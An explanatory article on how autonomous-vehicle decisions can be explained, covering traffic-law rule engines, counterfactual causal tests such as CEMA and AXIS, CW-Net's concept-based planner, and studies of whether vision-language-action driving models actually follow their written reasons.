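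In May 2026, Ignite, a software venture of the car parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, announced a commercial system of this kind with Samsung-owned Oxford Semantic Technologies. Tarre (2026) reports in *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance* that the system translates traffic laws into machine-readable rules and checks the vehicle's behaviour against them, in simulation and in operation.

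The system uses RDFox, a database that stores facts as a network of linked items and applies rules to them. For example, a car might be linked to its lane, and the lane to its speed limit. Oxford Semantic Technologies' *Reasonable Vehicles Rule the Road* describes how RDFox recalculates only the affected conclusions as new data stream in. This would suit driving, where most facts stay the same from one moment to the next.

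In Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, Felix Kortmann, the venture's chief technology officer, claims that manufacturers can generate "deterministic evidence" of safe and compliant behaviour for European type approval, the process that clears a vehicle for sale. He also claims that the software reduces the work of coding rules for each country. Deterministic means that the same facts and rules always give the same verdict, so an error in a rule, such as a wrong braking value, would recur every time the software applied it.

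*Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) reports that the partners "have demonstrated" the architecture, but the article is promotional. The companies don't appear to have published a technical paper on the system, or figures for how many rules it covers, how often its verdicts are wrong or how long a check takes in a car. Coverage matters because existing formalisations typically include only limited subsets of the rules, according to *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations* (2025). The announcement also doesn't explain who decides what a vague term means. In the abstract for a November 2026 talk, *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance*, Kortmann claims that the system handles ambiguity "systematically" and produces proof trees and decision logs, but gives no method.

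Peter Crocker, chief executive of Oxford Semantic Technologies, told Computer Weekly, "We can see exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way." Whether this is true depends on how the rules connect to the planner. Larkin's *A Complement to Machine Learning—Not a Replacement* (2026) reports that both companies want their system to work alongside machine learning. A learned planner could therefore still choose the manoeuvres.

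HELLA introduced its earlier Traffic Rules Engine in 2024. FORVIA HELLA (2025) says that the engine also assesses planned manoeuvres, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing company that worked on it, says that it reports deviations to the driving system in real time. A check like this could change what the car does, but neither description explains how the driving system has to respond.

### When the law is the reason

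Suppose a car with a learned planner stops at a junction with a stop sign. The network has learned to stop when the car ahead stops, and it would have done so here without the sign. In a legal check, the relevant facts are that the car was at the junction, there was a stop sign and a line, and the car stopped. If those facts are true, the verdict "lawful under Rule 171" is correct and justifies the stop, but it would be an unfaithful explanation of why the car stopped.

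*Leveraging Answer Set Programming for Continuous Monitoring, Fault Detection, and Explanation* (Klampfl and Wotawa, 2024) describes a checker that compares simulated lane-keeping systems with parts of a United Nations regulation every 0.1 seconds. If a car exceeds the speed limit, the checker reports "overspeeding" and can cite the speed and the limit. Because it only watches the car, it can't explain why the controller drove so fast. One printed version of the rule flags a car only above the limit, while another also flags a car at exactly the limit, so the verdict in that case depends on which version is used.

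A traffic law can help cause a manoeuvre if the legal check comes before the manoeuvre and can block it. Suppose the learned planner proposes to enter the junction, the logic component rejects this because of Rule 171, and the car stops instead. The explanation "Stopped because of the stop sign" is then faithful, since the car would have driven on without the rule. If the planner had proposed stopping, the check would only have approved its choice. If a planner derived its manoeuvres from the legal rules, as AUTO-DISCERN does from its driving rules, its explanations could cite those rules in both cases.

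The law often permits several manoeuvres. Behind a slow cyclist on a clear road, a car may overtake or stay behind, and both pass a legal check. The choice between them must depend on something else, such as the planner's penalty for delay. A lawful manoeuvre may also be a bad one. For example, Rule 125 of the Highway Code warns that driving at the speed limit is not necessarily safe.

Both the verdict and any veto depend on the recorded facts. Sartor and Wyner assume that the sensor output is correct, but their separate detector could help when it isn't. If the car fails to detect a stop sign, its log won't record a duty to stop, and a validator that relied on that log might find no violation. A roadside camera that reports that the car didn't stop gives the validator a reason to check for a sign.

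An engineer can tell from a log whether a traffic rule caused a particular stop only if the log records the planner's original proposal as well as the result of the legal check. If the log reads "enter junction: rejected under Rule 171" followed by "stop", the rule changed the manoeuvre. If it contains only the stop and a certificate that the stop was lawful, the engineer has to rerun the planner without the stop sign to see whether the vehicle would still have stopped.

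## CEMA: finding causes by simulating alternatives

A manoeuvre counterfactually depends on a condition if the vehicle would not have made it without that condition. Rerunning a planner without the stop sign tests for this dependence, which a derivation can't establish. The test's result is hard to interpret when two conditions were each enough for the manoeuvre, because the manoeuvre then depended on neither.

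CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) looks for causes by simulating how a scene could have gone differently, which doesn't require access to the planner's rules. A simulation shows only what happens when something changes, so someone still has to decide what counts as a cause.

### When two conditions were each enough

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, starts from the "but-for" test used in law: A caused B if, but for A, B would not have happened. This is a test of actual causation because it applies to a single event. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, model a general cause, such as how low friction between tyres and road makes traffic more dangerous, but such a model doesn't establish why a particular car braked on a wet evening.

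In the earlier crosswalk example, the car stops (S = 1) when there is both a pedestrian (P = 1) and a queue of traffic on the far side (Q = 1), and either is enough:

S = P ∨ Q

The sign ∨ means "or". There are four possibilities:

| Pedestrian | Queue | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops (what happened) |
| No | Yes | Stops |
| Yes | No | Stops |
| No | No | Drives on |

Either condition alone would have made the car stop, so by the but-for test neither of them caused the stop, which is hard to accept. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It also occurs in Autoware's demonstration with a red light and a pedestrian.

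Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines causes with structural equations, formulas like the one above that calculate one variable from others. The definition allows the but-for test under changed circumstances, within limits. Without the queue, the stop would have depended on the pedestrian, so the pedestrian was a cause. The queue was also a cause by the same reasoning.

Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets us hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. The queue was really there, so the pedestrian alone no longer passes the test. The pedestrian and the queue together do, because the car would drive on if both were absent, and each is then "part of a cause". A minimality condition excludes irrelevant facts, such as the pedestrian's red coat.

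The answer changes if the software checks for pedestrians first and skips the queue check once it has a reason to stop. Let PC mean that the pedestrian check calls for a stop, and QC that the queue check does:

PC = P

QC = Q ∧ not PC

S = PC ∨ QC

When the car stopped, PC was 1 and QC was 0. If we hold QC at 0 and remove the pedestrian, PC and S both become 0, so the pedestrian is a cause independently of the queue. Removing the queue changes nothing because PC is still 1, so the queue is not a cause. This pattern is called preemption.

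A log that lists only the pedestrian would then record the actual cause, but an engineer could still wrongly infer from it that the car would have driven on without her. Halpern and Pearl stress that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and here the cause differs between two models of the same street. The right model depends on the order in which the software runs its checks. Engineers can read that order from hand-written code, but not from a neural network.

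*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one of the later definitions, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. This definition is the closest to a derivation, since every condition in a proof without superfluous steps is such an element.

### Taking objects away and adding them

Overdetermination also causes problems in practice. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that yields to two approaching vehicles before turning left at a T-junction. If a program removes either vehicle, the car still has to wait for the other, so a method that removes one object at a time would label both irrelevant.

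They solve this by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time. Each approaching vehicle then makes the car stop by itself, so both count as relevant. But this test has the opposite weakness. Suppose a car brakes behind a slow van because another car is alongside in the left lane. On an otherwise empty road, the car in the left lane changes nothing, so the test would miss it.

| Scene | Removing one object at a time | Adding one object to an empty road |
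|---|---|---|
| Two approaching cars, each enough to block the turn | Finds neither | Finds both |
| Slow van ahead and a car alongside | Finds both | Finds only the van |

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, avoid both errors by testing groups of objects. A sufficient explanation is a minimal group that reproduces the outcome on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal group whose removal from the full scene prevents the outcome. A group is minimal if no smaller group within it has the same effect, and there can be several minimal groups.

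In one example, a simulated car with a neural controller hits an obstacle. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does. An engineer could use a group like 3, 5 and 6 to reproduce the crash, but would need a group like 1 and 3 to find out how to prevent it.

Yaacov and colleagues also use an object's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary group that contains it. In the crosswalk example, the pedestrian and the queue would each have a responsibility of 1/2.

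Testing groups of obstacles takes many simulations. With 19 obstacles, one of which the researchers kept in place, there are 262,144 combinations to remove. Yaacov and colleagues first try 50 random removals and use the results to decide which obstacles to test next. Across their tracks, this method took between 52 and 2,305 simulations to find a necessary explanation, while searching the groups in order of size took between 159 and 3,169.

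### How CEMA ranks causes

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, take another approach with CEMA. They keep the same vehicles in the scene and vary what those vehicles do. In their main example, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle and slows down to turn right at a junction. The ego vehicle moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA then works as follows:

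1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change. To find causes in the behaviour of other vehicles, it also goes back past the ego vehicle's previous action, within limits of 2 and 5 seconds.
2. It simulates 100 futures from that moment. In each one, it draws a destination and a path for every other vehicle from the predicted possibilities, and the car's own planner, IGP2, chooses the ego vehicle's manoeuvres.
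3. It records whether the ego vehicle changed lane in each future, along with the time to its destination, any collision and how hard it accelerated.
4. It describes the vehicles' motion with yes-or-no factors, such as "decelerated", "stopped" or "slower than the ego vehicle".
5. It ranks the factors and puts the highest-ranked ones into a sentence.

There are two rankings. The first covers what other vehicles did. CEMA fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability p of the lane change from the factors:

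ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight w measures how strongly the factor is associated with the lane change.

Suppose the vehicle ahead slows down in 60 of the 100 futures, and the ego vehicle changes lane in 54 of those 60 but in only 4 of the other 40. The odds of a lane change are 54 to 6, or 9, in the first group and 4 to 36, or 1/9, in the second. If the slowdown were the only factor, its weight would be ln 9 − ln(1/9), or about 4.4. Suppose also that a vehicle further back brakes in 50 of the futures. If the ego vehicle changes lane in 29 of those and in 29 of the other 50, the braking has a weight of 0.

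The second ranking covers the ego vehicle's purposes. For each quantity the planner tries to improve, CEMA calculates:

effect = average score with the lane change − average score without it

In the example, time to the destination had the largest effect. CEMA's first answer was that changing lanes would get the car there sooner. Its answer to a follow-up question was that the other vehicle would be slower.

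CEMA fits one regression for the time before the manoeuvre and another for the time from its start onwards, because the same factor can make a manoeuvre more likely at one moment and less likely at another. The important factor in the earlier period was that the other vehicle had been faster and cut in, and in the later period it was that the other vehicle slowed down.

The measure comes from a psychological theory that people choose causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which factors correlate with the outcome. It works well for overdetermined outcomes. If the pedestrian and the queue each appeared independently in half of 100 futures, the car would stop in all 50 futures with the pedestrian but in only about 25 of the 50 without her, so both she and the queue would rank as causes.

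However, correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than a direct test. If one car always brakes when the car in front of it does, both cars' braking will correlate with the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, and the regression may attribute part of the effect to the wrong car. An engineer could check by changing only one car's behaviour and running the planner again.

### Four driving scenes

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenes that already had expert explanations:

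| Scene | Ego vehicle's manoeuvre | Expert explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Road before a junction | Changes to the left lane | The vehicle ahead is slowing down to turn right |
| Junction where it must give way | Turns right without waiting | A vehicle on the left has stopped to let oncoming traffic pass |
| Roundabout | Enters without waiting | The approaching vehicle is about to leave |
| Busy main road | Merges early | A vehicle has stopped to leave a gap |

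CEMA's highest-ranked causes agreed with the experts in all four scenes. The researchers then added irrelevant traffic. With 20 vehicles in the first scene, CEMA still found the important factors among 180. It also found them with far fewer than 100 simulated futures.

These are good results for a small set of scenes, but the experts were not independent. Their explanations come from the paper that introduced IGP2, and two of that paper's authors also worked on CEMA. The tests also assumed that the ego vehicle could see everything relevant on the road, so they don't cover a missed or misclassified object.

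### "Why brake rather than change lane?"

A car's manoeuvre usually depends on more conditions than people want in an explanation. People narrow them down by asking a contrastive question, which compares what happened with an alternative, called the foil.

Suppose a car brakes behind a slow van on a wet road while another car is alongside in the left lane. An engineer changes one condition at a time and reruns the planner:

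| Change | What the car does | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the van | Keeps its speed | Why brake rather than keep going? |
| Remove the car alongside | Changes lane | Why brake rather than change lane? |
| Dry the road | Brakes slightly later | Neither |

The vehicle braked instead of changing lane because of the car alongside, so "There was a car in the left lane" is a complete answer to the second question, even though it leaves out most of the scene. The van also caused the braking, but mentioning it doesn't answer that question, because the van would have been a reason to change lane too.

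CEMA answers contrastive questions by comparing simulated futures that contain the foil, the alternative being asked about, with those that contain the actual manoeuvre. When asked why the ego vehicle would change lanes, it gave the shorter travel time as the reason. It gave the same reason when asked why the car wasn't going straight, answering that going straight would take longer. The comparison is impossible if the foil never occurs, for example if the question is about a lane change and the planner doesn't change lanes in any of the 100 simulated futures.

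*D'BEAST* (2026) applies the same kind of question to a driving agent's training. To explain why the agent chose action A rather than B, it searches for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal from the training log makes the agent stop preferring A. This explanation could help a developer trace the source of a behaviour, but it would be of little use to a passenger.

The smallest answer isn't always useful. In the crash that Yaacov and colleagues analysed, removing the obstacle the car hit would obviously have prevented the collision, so they kept it in place and made the program look for other causes.

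### What people thought of the explanations

Gyevnar and colleagues also compared CEMA's explanations with human ones. In a first survey, 54 people watched short animations and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. For each of the four scenes, the researchers kept 25 of the best explanations and added five from CEMA. In a second survey, 200 people each watched two scenes and rated ten explanations per scene from 1 to 5. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that they came from the car.

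CEMA's explanations did about as well as the human ones. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, which the paper reports as not significant, and 0.22 points lower when CEMA's were not in bold, which was significant. The first difference is small whether or not it is significant, but its reported p-value of 0.21 is puzzling, because a difference of 0.16 with the printed standard error of 0.08 implies a p-value near 0.05.

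Half of the participants answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, but this group had read both human and CEMA explanations, so the comparison can't show that CEMA's were responsible. Participants also rated how well each statement explained what they saw. They had no access to the planner, so these ratings can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

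A counterfactual may be a good way to find a cause but not the best way to explain it. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* analysed explanations that 54 people wrote for 14 scenes and 382 others rated. Raters preferred explanations written to give the car's purpose over those written to describe how the scene could have gone differently. The comparison is a little unfair to counterfactuals, because their prompt asked for changes that would make the car act differently, which is not quite a request for an explanation. Still, the result supports CEMA's approach of finding reasons through simulation, then stating them in terms of purposes and other vehicles.

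### A language model that questions the simulator

Some of CEMA's designers introduced AXIS in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025). AXIS replaces CEMA's statistical ranking with a language model that sends requests to a driving simulator, such as removing vehicle 1 or making it turn at a certain time. After reading the result, the model drafts an explanation and can send another request, for up to ten rounds. AXIS can therefore remove a vehicle from the scene, whereas CEMA varies only its behaviour.

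In tests with five language models on ten scenes, some with hidden vehicles or irrational drivers, AXIS raised the correctness score by 7 to 21% compared with the same models without a simulator. The best score was 4.23 out of 5, up from 3.59. With the explanations, the evaluator predicted the vehicle's goal more accurately for four of the five models, but its predictions of the next action improved for two and got worse for three.

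These gains probably overstate the benefit. The evaluator was another language model, Claude 3.5, not a group of people. The researchers also used its preference and correctness scores to select the best explanation from all the rounds, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt. Picking the best of several attempts would raise the average score even if the simulations had not helped.

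The language model also selects which alternatives to test. One model sometimes removed an unrelated vehicle in a late round and then based its explanation on that result alone. CEMA's random sampling is less selective, but it doesn't rely on a language model to choose the right alternatives.

### What a simulated cause depends on

The main advantage of simulation is that engineers can treat the planner as a black box. They only need to run it on a changed scene and observe its output. But they also have to supply three things that a derivation doesn't require.

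CEMA needs a model of how other road users would behave. To explain the planner's choice, the planner's own predictions are the right ones to use, even if they were wrong, because the choice was based on them. To find out what would really have happened on the road, engineers need accurate predictions. Gyevnar and colleagues made the predicted behaviours more and more equally likely, and CEMA's ranking of causes hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the test only changed the probabilities of behaviours that were already predicted, and IGP2 predicts at most three paths per vehicle. Changing those probabilities cannot add a behaviour that the predictions omit, such as a driver running a red light.

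CEMA also can't rank anything that happened before the point it rolls back to, because that part of the scene is the same in every simulated future. If the car is slow because of a sign it passed ten seconds earlier, the sign gets no weight. The same applies to anything the simulation never varies, such as the road layout.

The third is computing time. Recalculating one trajectory in Autoware takes about 160 ms, according to Lusvarghi and colleagues, so 100 alternatives run one after another would take at least 16 seconds. That is fast enough for an engineer but too slow for a driver who has to take over. A reason code needs no extra simulations, and AUTO-DISCERN produces its proof along with the decision.

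Lusvarghi and colleagues avoid the delay by training a separate model on the results of earlier simulations. The model takes 0.9 ms to estimate how much an object affects Autoware's trajectory. Its typical error is 0.5 m, while the largest effects are about 10 m. Because it predicts the result of a counterfactual test instead of running one, it can be wrong about a particular case. They trained it for a single intersection with no traffic lights or pedestrians.

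Learned planners bring a further difficulty, because their output can change for reasons unrelated to the scene. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes to find out which ones affected PlanT 2.0, a neural network planner. Merely listing the same objects in a different order could change the planned speed by 2.0 m/s or the path by an average of 1.5 m. They therefore counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect than that:

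relevance = max(change in speed / 2.0, change in path / 1.5) > 1

An object that changes the speed by 3 m/s and the path by 0.3 m has a relevance of 1.5, so it counts. One that changes only the speed, by 1.5 m/s, has a relevance of 0.75 and doesn't count, although its effect may be real. *What Do They See?* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in a model that produces a different trajectory each time it runs, by comparing the average of several trajectories with the object to the average without it.

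Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used their results to check the popular shortcut of reading the planner's attention weights, which control how much information the network takes from each object. The weights worked fairly well on straight single-lane roads but often picked out the wrong objects on multi-lane roads and at intersections. Some of those errors may come from the test itself. If either of two approaching cars would make the planner yield on its own, removing just one changes nothing, so their test would classify both cars as irrelevant and the planner's attention to them as a mistake.

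## Learned planners: CW-Net's concepts and language-model reasons

Counterfactual tests can show what a learned planner's choice depended on, but someone has to run simulations for each manoeuvre. Developers can instead build the planner so that it outputs a reason every time it chooses a trajectory. In CW-Net, a neural network calculates named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and uses them to score possible trajectories. Other planners, including Nvidia's Alpamayo models, first generate a sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and then the trajectory. Sentences can cover far more situations than a fixed list of concepts, but making the trajectory depend on them is harder.

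### Concepts between the network and its choice

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) comes from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the research in September 2026.

The method starts with a trained planner that scores a set of candidate trajectories and picks the best. Let z be the numbers that the network's earlier layers calculate from the scene and the candidates. The last layer, f, turns z into a score for each candidate i. In simplified notation, the original planner's choice is:

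chosen trajectory = argmax_i f_i(z)

Here argmax_i means the candidate with the highest score. CW-Net replaces f with two steps. A classifier, c, converts z into one value for each named concept, and a new layer, g, calculates the scores from those values:

chosen trajectory = argmax_i g_i(c(z))

The new layer receives the concept values but not z. The researchers trained the classifier on scenes that were each labelled with several concepts, and they trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's choices so that the concepts wouldn't make it drive worse. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and helped to develop the method, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading planners in a benchmark.

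A toy version has only two trajectories, driving on and stopping. Stopping always scores 0. Let v be the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" and b the value of "close to cyclist", each between 0 and 1, and suppose that:

score for driving on = 1 − 2v − 2b

| v (stopped vehicle) | b (cyclist) | Score for driving on | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Drive on |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 | Stop |
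| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Drive on |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −2.6 | Stop |

When v is 0.9 and b is 0, an engineer can set v to 0 and recalculate the score without simulating any traffic. The score rises to 1 and the planner drives on, so the stop depended on "approaching stopped vehicle". CW-Net is causally faithful in the sense that the scene can affect the planner's choice only by changing the concept values.

If both values are 0.9, the stop is overdetermined, because setting either one to 0 still leaves a score of −0.8.

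The guarantee also covers only a concept's value, not whether its name fits the scene. If v rises when there is no stopped vehicle, it still affects the score in the same way, and a person who reads the name will misunderstand the scene. The guarantee doesn't cover the original planner, f, either. When CW-Net runs in parallel with f, the car follows f and the concepts have no effect on the trajectory. The concepts may still describe something in z, but f may have used something else.

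### Three wrong guesses on a test track

The researchers installed CW-Net on a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track with an experienced safety driver. The planner was, according to Tomov, an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so the driver had real mistakes to explain. In three tests, the driver's first explanation was wrong.

In their preprint, Kenny and colleagues describe a test in which the driver thought the car was responding to a drop-off zone, while the concepts indicated parked cars. The correction matters because a driver who blames the zone will expect the same behaviour in an empty drop-off zone and be surprised by it next to parked cars elsewhere. However, according to a footnote, this test used the parallel version of CW-Net, in which the concepts did not determine the trajectory, so the causal guarantee doesn't cover this explanation.

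In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the problem. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was treating the road as if a stopped vehicle were ahead, although there was none. Removing the cone was a counterfactual test that ruled out the driver's explanation, but a test of this kind could not have revealed the right one, because there was no vehicle to remove. With the display, the driver could expect the car to stop at that spot with or without a cone.

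In the third test, the car repeatedly approached a cyclist and stopped each time, so the driver assumed that the planner was stopping for the cyclist. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was not basing its choice on the cyclist. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because a rule-based emergency braking procedure, separate from the learned planner, took over when the car got too close.

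The published accounts differ slightly on what went wrong. MIT News reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the vehicle detected the cyclist but the experimental planner didn't use this in its decisions. Both can be true if the perception system passed the detection to the planner and the planner didn't use it.

After seeing the display, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis of the braking showed this was justified. Without the display, every successful stop would have increased the driver's confidence in a planner that had failed each time. These tests convincingly show that a person can misread a car's behaviour and that concepts can correct the mistake. They can't show how often this happens, because they used a planner with known gaps and covered a small number of situations.

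### Online studies and false alarms

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 participants rated how much they agreed with a wrong belief about the car. In the preprint, mean agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The explanations weakened the wrong belief, but participants could have given it up without finding the right explanation.

The *Nature* version adds larger online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas. According to MIT News, the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the vehicle would do. Prediction is a better test than agreement because researchers can check it against the car's actual behaviour. It is also closer to what a driver needs. Other experiments have examined drivers who have to share control with the car.

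An explanation can help people only if its concepts are reasonably accurate. In the preprint, concept precision was 23%, meaning that more than three in four of the classifier's reports of a concept were false alarms.

Low precision is common when a concept is rare. Suppose a concept applies in 1% of scenes, and the classifier detects it in 90% of those scenes but also reports it in 3% of the others. In 10,000 scenes, it would report the concept correctly 90 times and incorrectly 297 times, which is a precision of 23%. It would still be correct about whether the concept was present or absent in about 97% of scenes. Precision matters more to a driver who sees "close to cyclist" light up and wants to know whether to believe it.

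MIT News reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples, which lets it identify concepts accurately in many settings. The preprint's 23% figure may therefore not apply to the published version.

An explanation can be faithful even when it reports a false alarm. In the cone test, there was no stopped vehicle on the road, but "approaching stopped vehicle" usefully explained why the car had stopped. An engineer would want to see that false alarm, but the same message might lead a passenger to look for a vehicle that isn't there. The passenger might need a message that separates what the planner acted on from what is really on the road.

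### What the concepts leave out

CW-Net doesn't explain why a concept became active. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data, but the display couldn't show which feature of the track had misled the network. It might have been the road layout or the position of the kerb. An engineer could investigate by changing parts of the scene and checking whether the concept's value changes.

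CW-Net's list of concepts is also limited. Suppose the original planner brakes for flooded roads and CW-Net has no concept for flooding. Training rewards CW-Net for copying the braking, but everything that influences its choice has to pass through its concepts. It may therefore fail to brake, or it may learn to raise "approaching stopped vehicle" on flooded roads too. The labels discourage this but can't rule it out. The researchers could add more concepts, but only after someone notices which are missing.

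CW-Net also doesn't explain braking that starts outside it. In the cyclist test, its concepts explained the planner's choice to keep going, but the emergency braking procedure stopped the car. The display alerted the driver to a problem with the planner, but only further analysis established which part of the system had braked. Autoware's emergency braking leaves the same gap in explanation.

The log has to record both the planner's choice and the intervention that replaced it, as with a veto from a legal check. If the car displays only the planner's concepts, it can explain the planner faithfully while carrying out a manoeuvre the planner did not choose.

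### Planners that write a reason first

Tomov contrasts CW-Net with methods that explain driving in ordinary language. Such explanations are understandable but may be inaccurate. Many recent planners that produce them are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and text and output text and a driving trajectory.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on one such model, describes a sequence with four parts:

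1. recent images from several cameras
2. the car's recent motion
3. a short reason, which Nvidia calls a Chain of Causation
4. a trajectory of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart

Alpamayo generates each part from everything before it, so the trajectory can depend on the reason, but it can also depend directly on the images and the car's motion. The network learns during training how much to use each. In CW-Net, by contrast, the scene can affect the scores only through the concepts.

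Nvidia designed the reasons in its training data to avoid some faults of earlier datasets, such as vague advice to be cautious. Each example has at most one decision about speed and one about steering, both from a fixed list. The reason may cite only things that were visible before the decision and influenced it. People and AI models produced these labels from recorded drives, so the labels are still observers' accounts, like the ones Kim and colleagues collected, but they follow much stricter rules.

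Nvidia then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make the trajectories match the reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this improved the consistency between the two by 37%. But a reason and a trajectory can agree without one determining the other. If the camera shows a red light, the model may independently generate the reason "Stop for the red light" and a stopping trajectory.

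### Taking the reason away

The most direct test is to remove the reason and see whether the trajectory changes. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 examples, with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to the planning scores, but they became much worse without text about the car's speed, past positions and route. One model that had this text but no images or reasoning planned at least as well as the full version.

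A car's recent motion is a good guide to where it will be in a few seconds, so the models could take a shortcut by planning from that motion. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. Their dataset may have encouraged this, because they showed another language model, GPT-4.1, the path the human driver went on to take and then had it write the reasons. The reasons were therefore rationalizations from the start. The comparison is also between separately trained models. A model that never learned to write reasons may have learned another way to plan, so the comparison doesn't show how a model that does write reasons uses them.

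Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, avoided this problem by hiding the reasoning from the part of an already trained model that produces the trajectory. They tested the models on recordings of unusual situations, such as road closures and accidents, and scored each plan from 0 for a crash to 10 for a trajectory like an expert's. With the reasoning hidden, Alpamayo 1.5's score rose from 4.69 to 4.81, and the newer Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 5.10. When the researchers made the reasoning nonsensical, the trajectories remained largely sensible.

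The stated actions also often differed from the planned ones. Wagner and colleagues compared four steering and acceleration actions in each reason with those in the planned trajectory. All four matched in only 14% of scenarios for Alpamayo 2 and 16% for Alpamayo 1.5. A single mismatch was enough to fail a scenario, and 56% of Alpamayo 2's individual actions did match. An automatic classifier read the actions from the text, so some mismatches may be classifier errors. Still, Alpamayo 2's stated actions were among the least consistent with its plans of the ten models tested, even though it was the best planner.

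### Changing the reason instead

Removing a written reason can hide its influence on the planner. If the images and the reason both indicate a stop, the images alone are enough to make the planner stop, just as one of two approaching cars can be enough after the other is removed. Replacing the reason with one that contradicts the images is a more revealing test.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran both tests on four models. They deleted a model's reason, replaced it with meaningless symbols, or changed its decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Then they measured the average distance between the old and new trajectories. Since rewording alone might move a trajectory slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

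Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's reason moved its trajectory by 0.64 m, which shows that the reason's meaning affects the trajectory. This effect would not be apparent from deleting the reason alone, which moved the trajectory by only 0.005 m more than a paraphrase did. The images have a much larger effect. Blanking the cameras moved the trajectory by 3.28 m, about five times as far as rewriting the decision did.

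AutoVLA, another model in the study, responded in the opposite way. Deleting its reason moved the trajectory by 0.45 m, while changing the decision moved it by 0.01 to 0.20 m. The trajectory depended more on whether there was text than on what the text meant.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted different texts into ORION, a model that describes the scene before it gives a driving decision. One text made the model plan to travel 0.44 m less over the next 3 seconds. The same text with its words shuffled reduced the distance by 0.43 m, and repetitions of the word "depicts" reduced it by 0.85 m. The text influenced the trajectory, but not through its meaning, so it can't serve as a reason.

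In the same study, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty simulated road, the researchers repeatedly inserted text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the ego vehicle was 20.1 m behind where it would otherwise have been. Text that called for acceleration made the model plan to travel slightly further.

Comparing the models shows why agreement is a poor test of faithfulness:

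| Model | Does the trajectory agree with the reason? | Does the reason's meaning affect the trajectory? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Usually: it went in the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes | Slightly |
| ORION | Usually: 74 to 100% agreement on speed, depending on the situation | Hardly at all |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Often not: it went in the stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes | Yes, but less than the images do |

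Nguyen and colleagues explain the agreement between ORION's stated reasons and its trajectories as two separate responses to the same images. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, the stated reason does influence the trajectory, but the images can influence it more strongly in another direction, so the trajectory may not match the reason.

The figure of 71 in 155 may make Alpamayo 1.5 look worse than it is. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by whether the trajectory ended to the left or right of the car's starting line. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right. But bends can't easily explain why the trajectories for "left" and "right" differed by a median of only 0.01 m.

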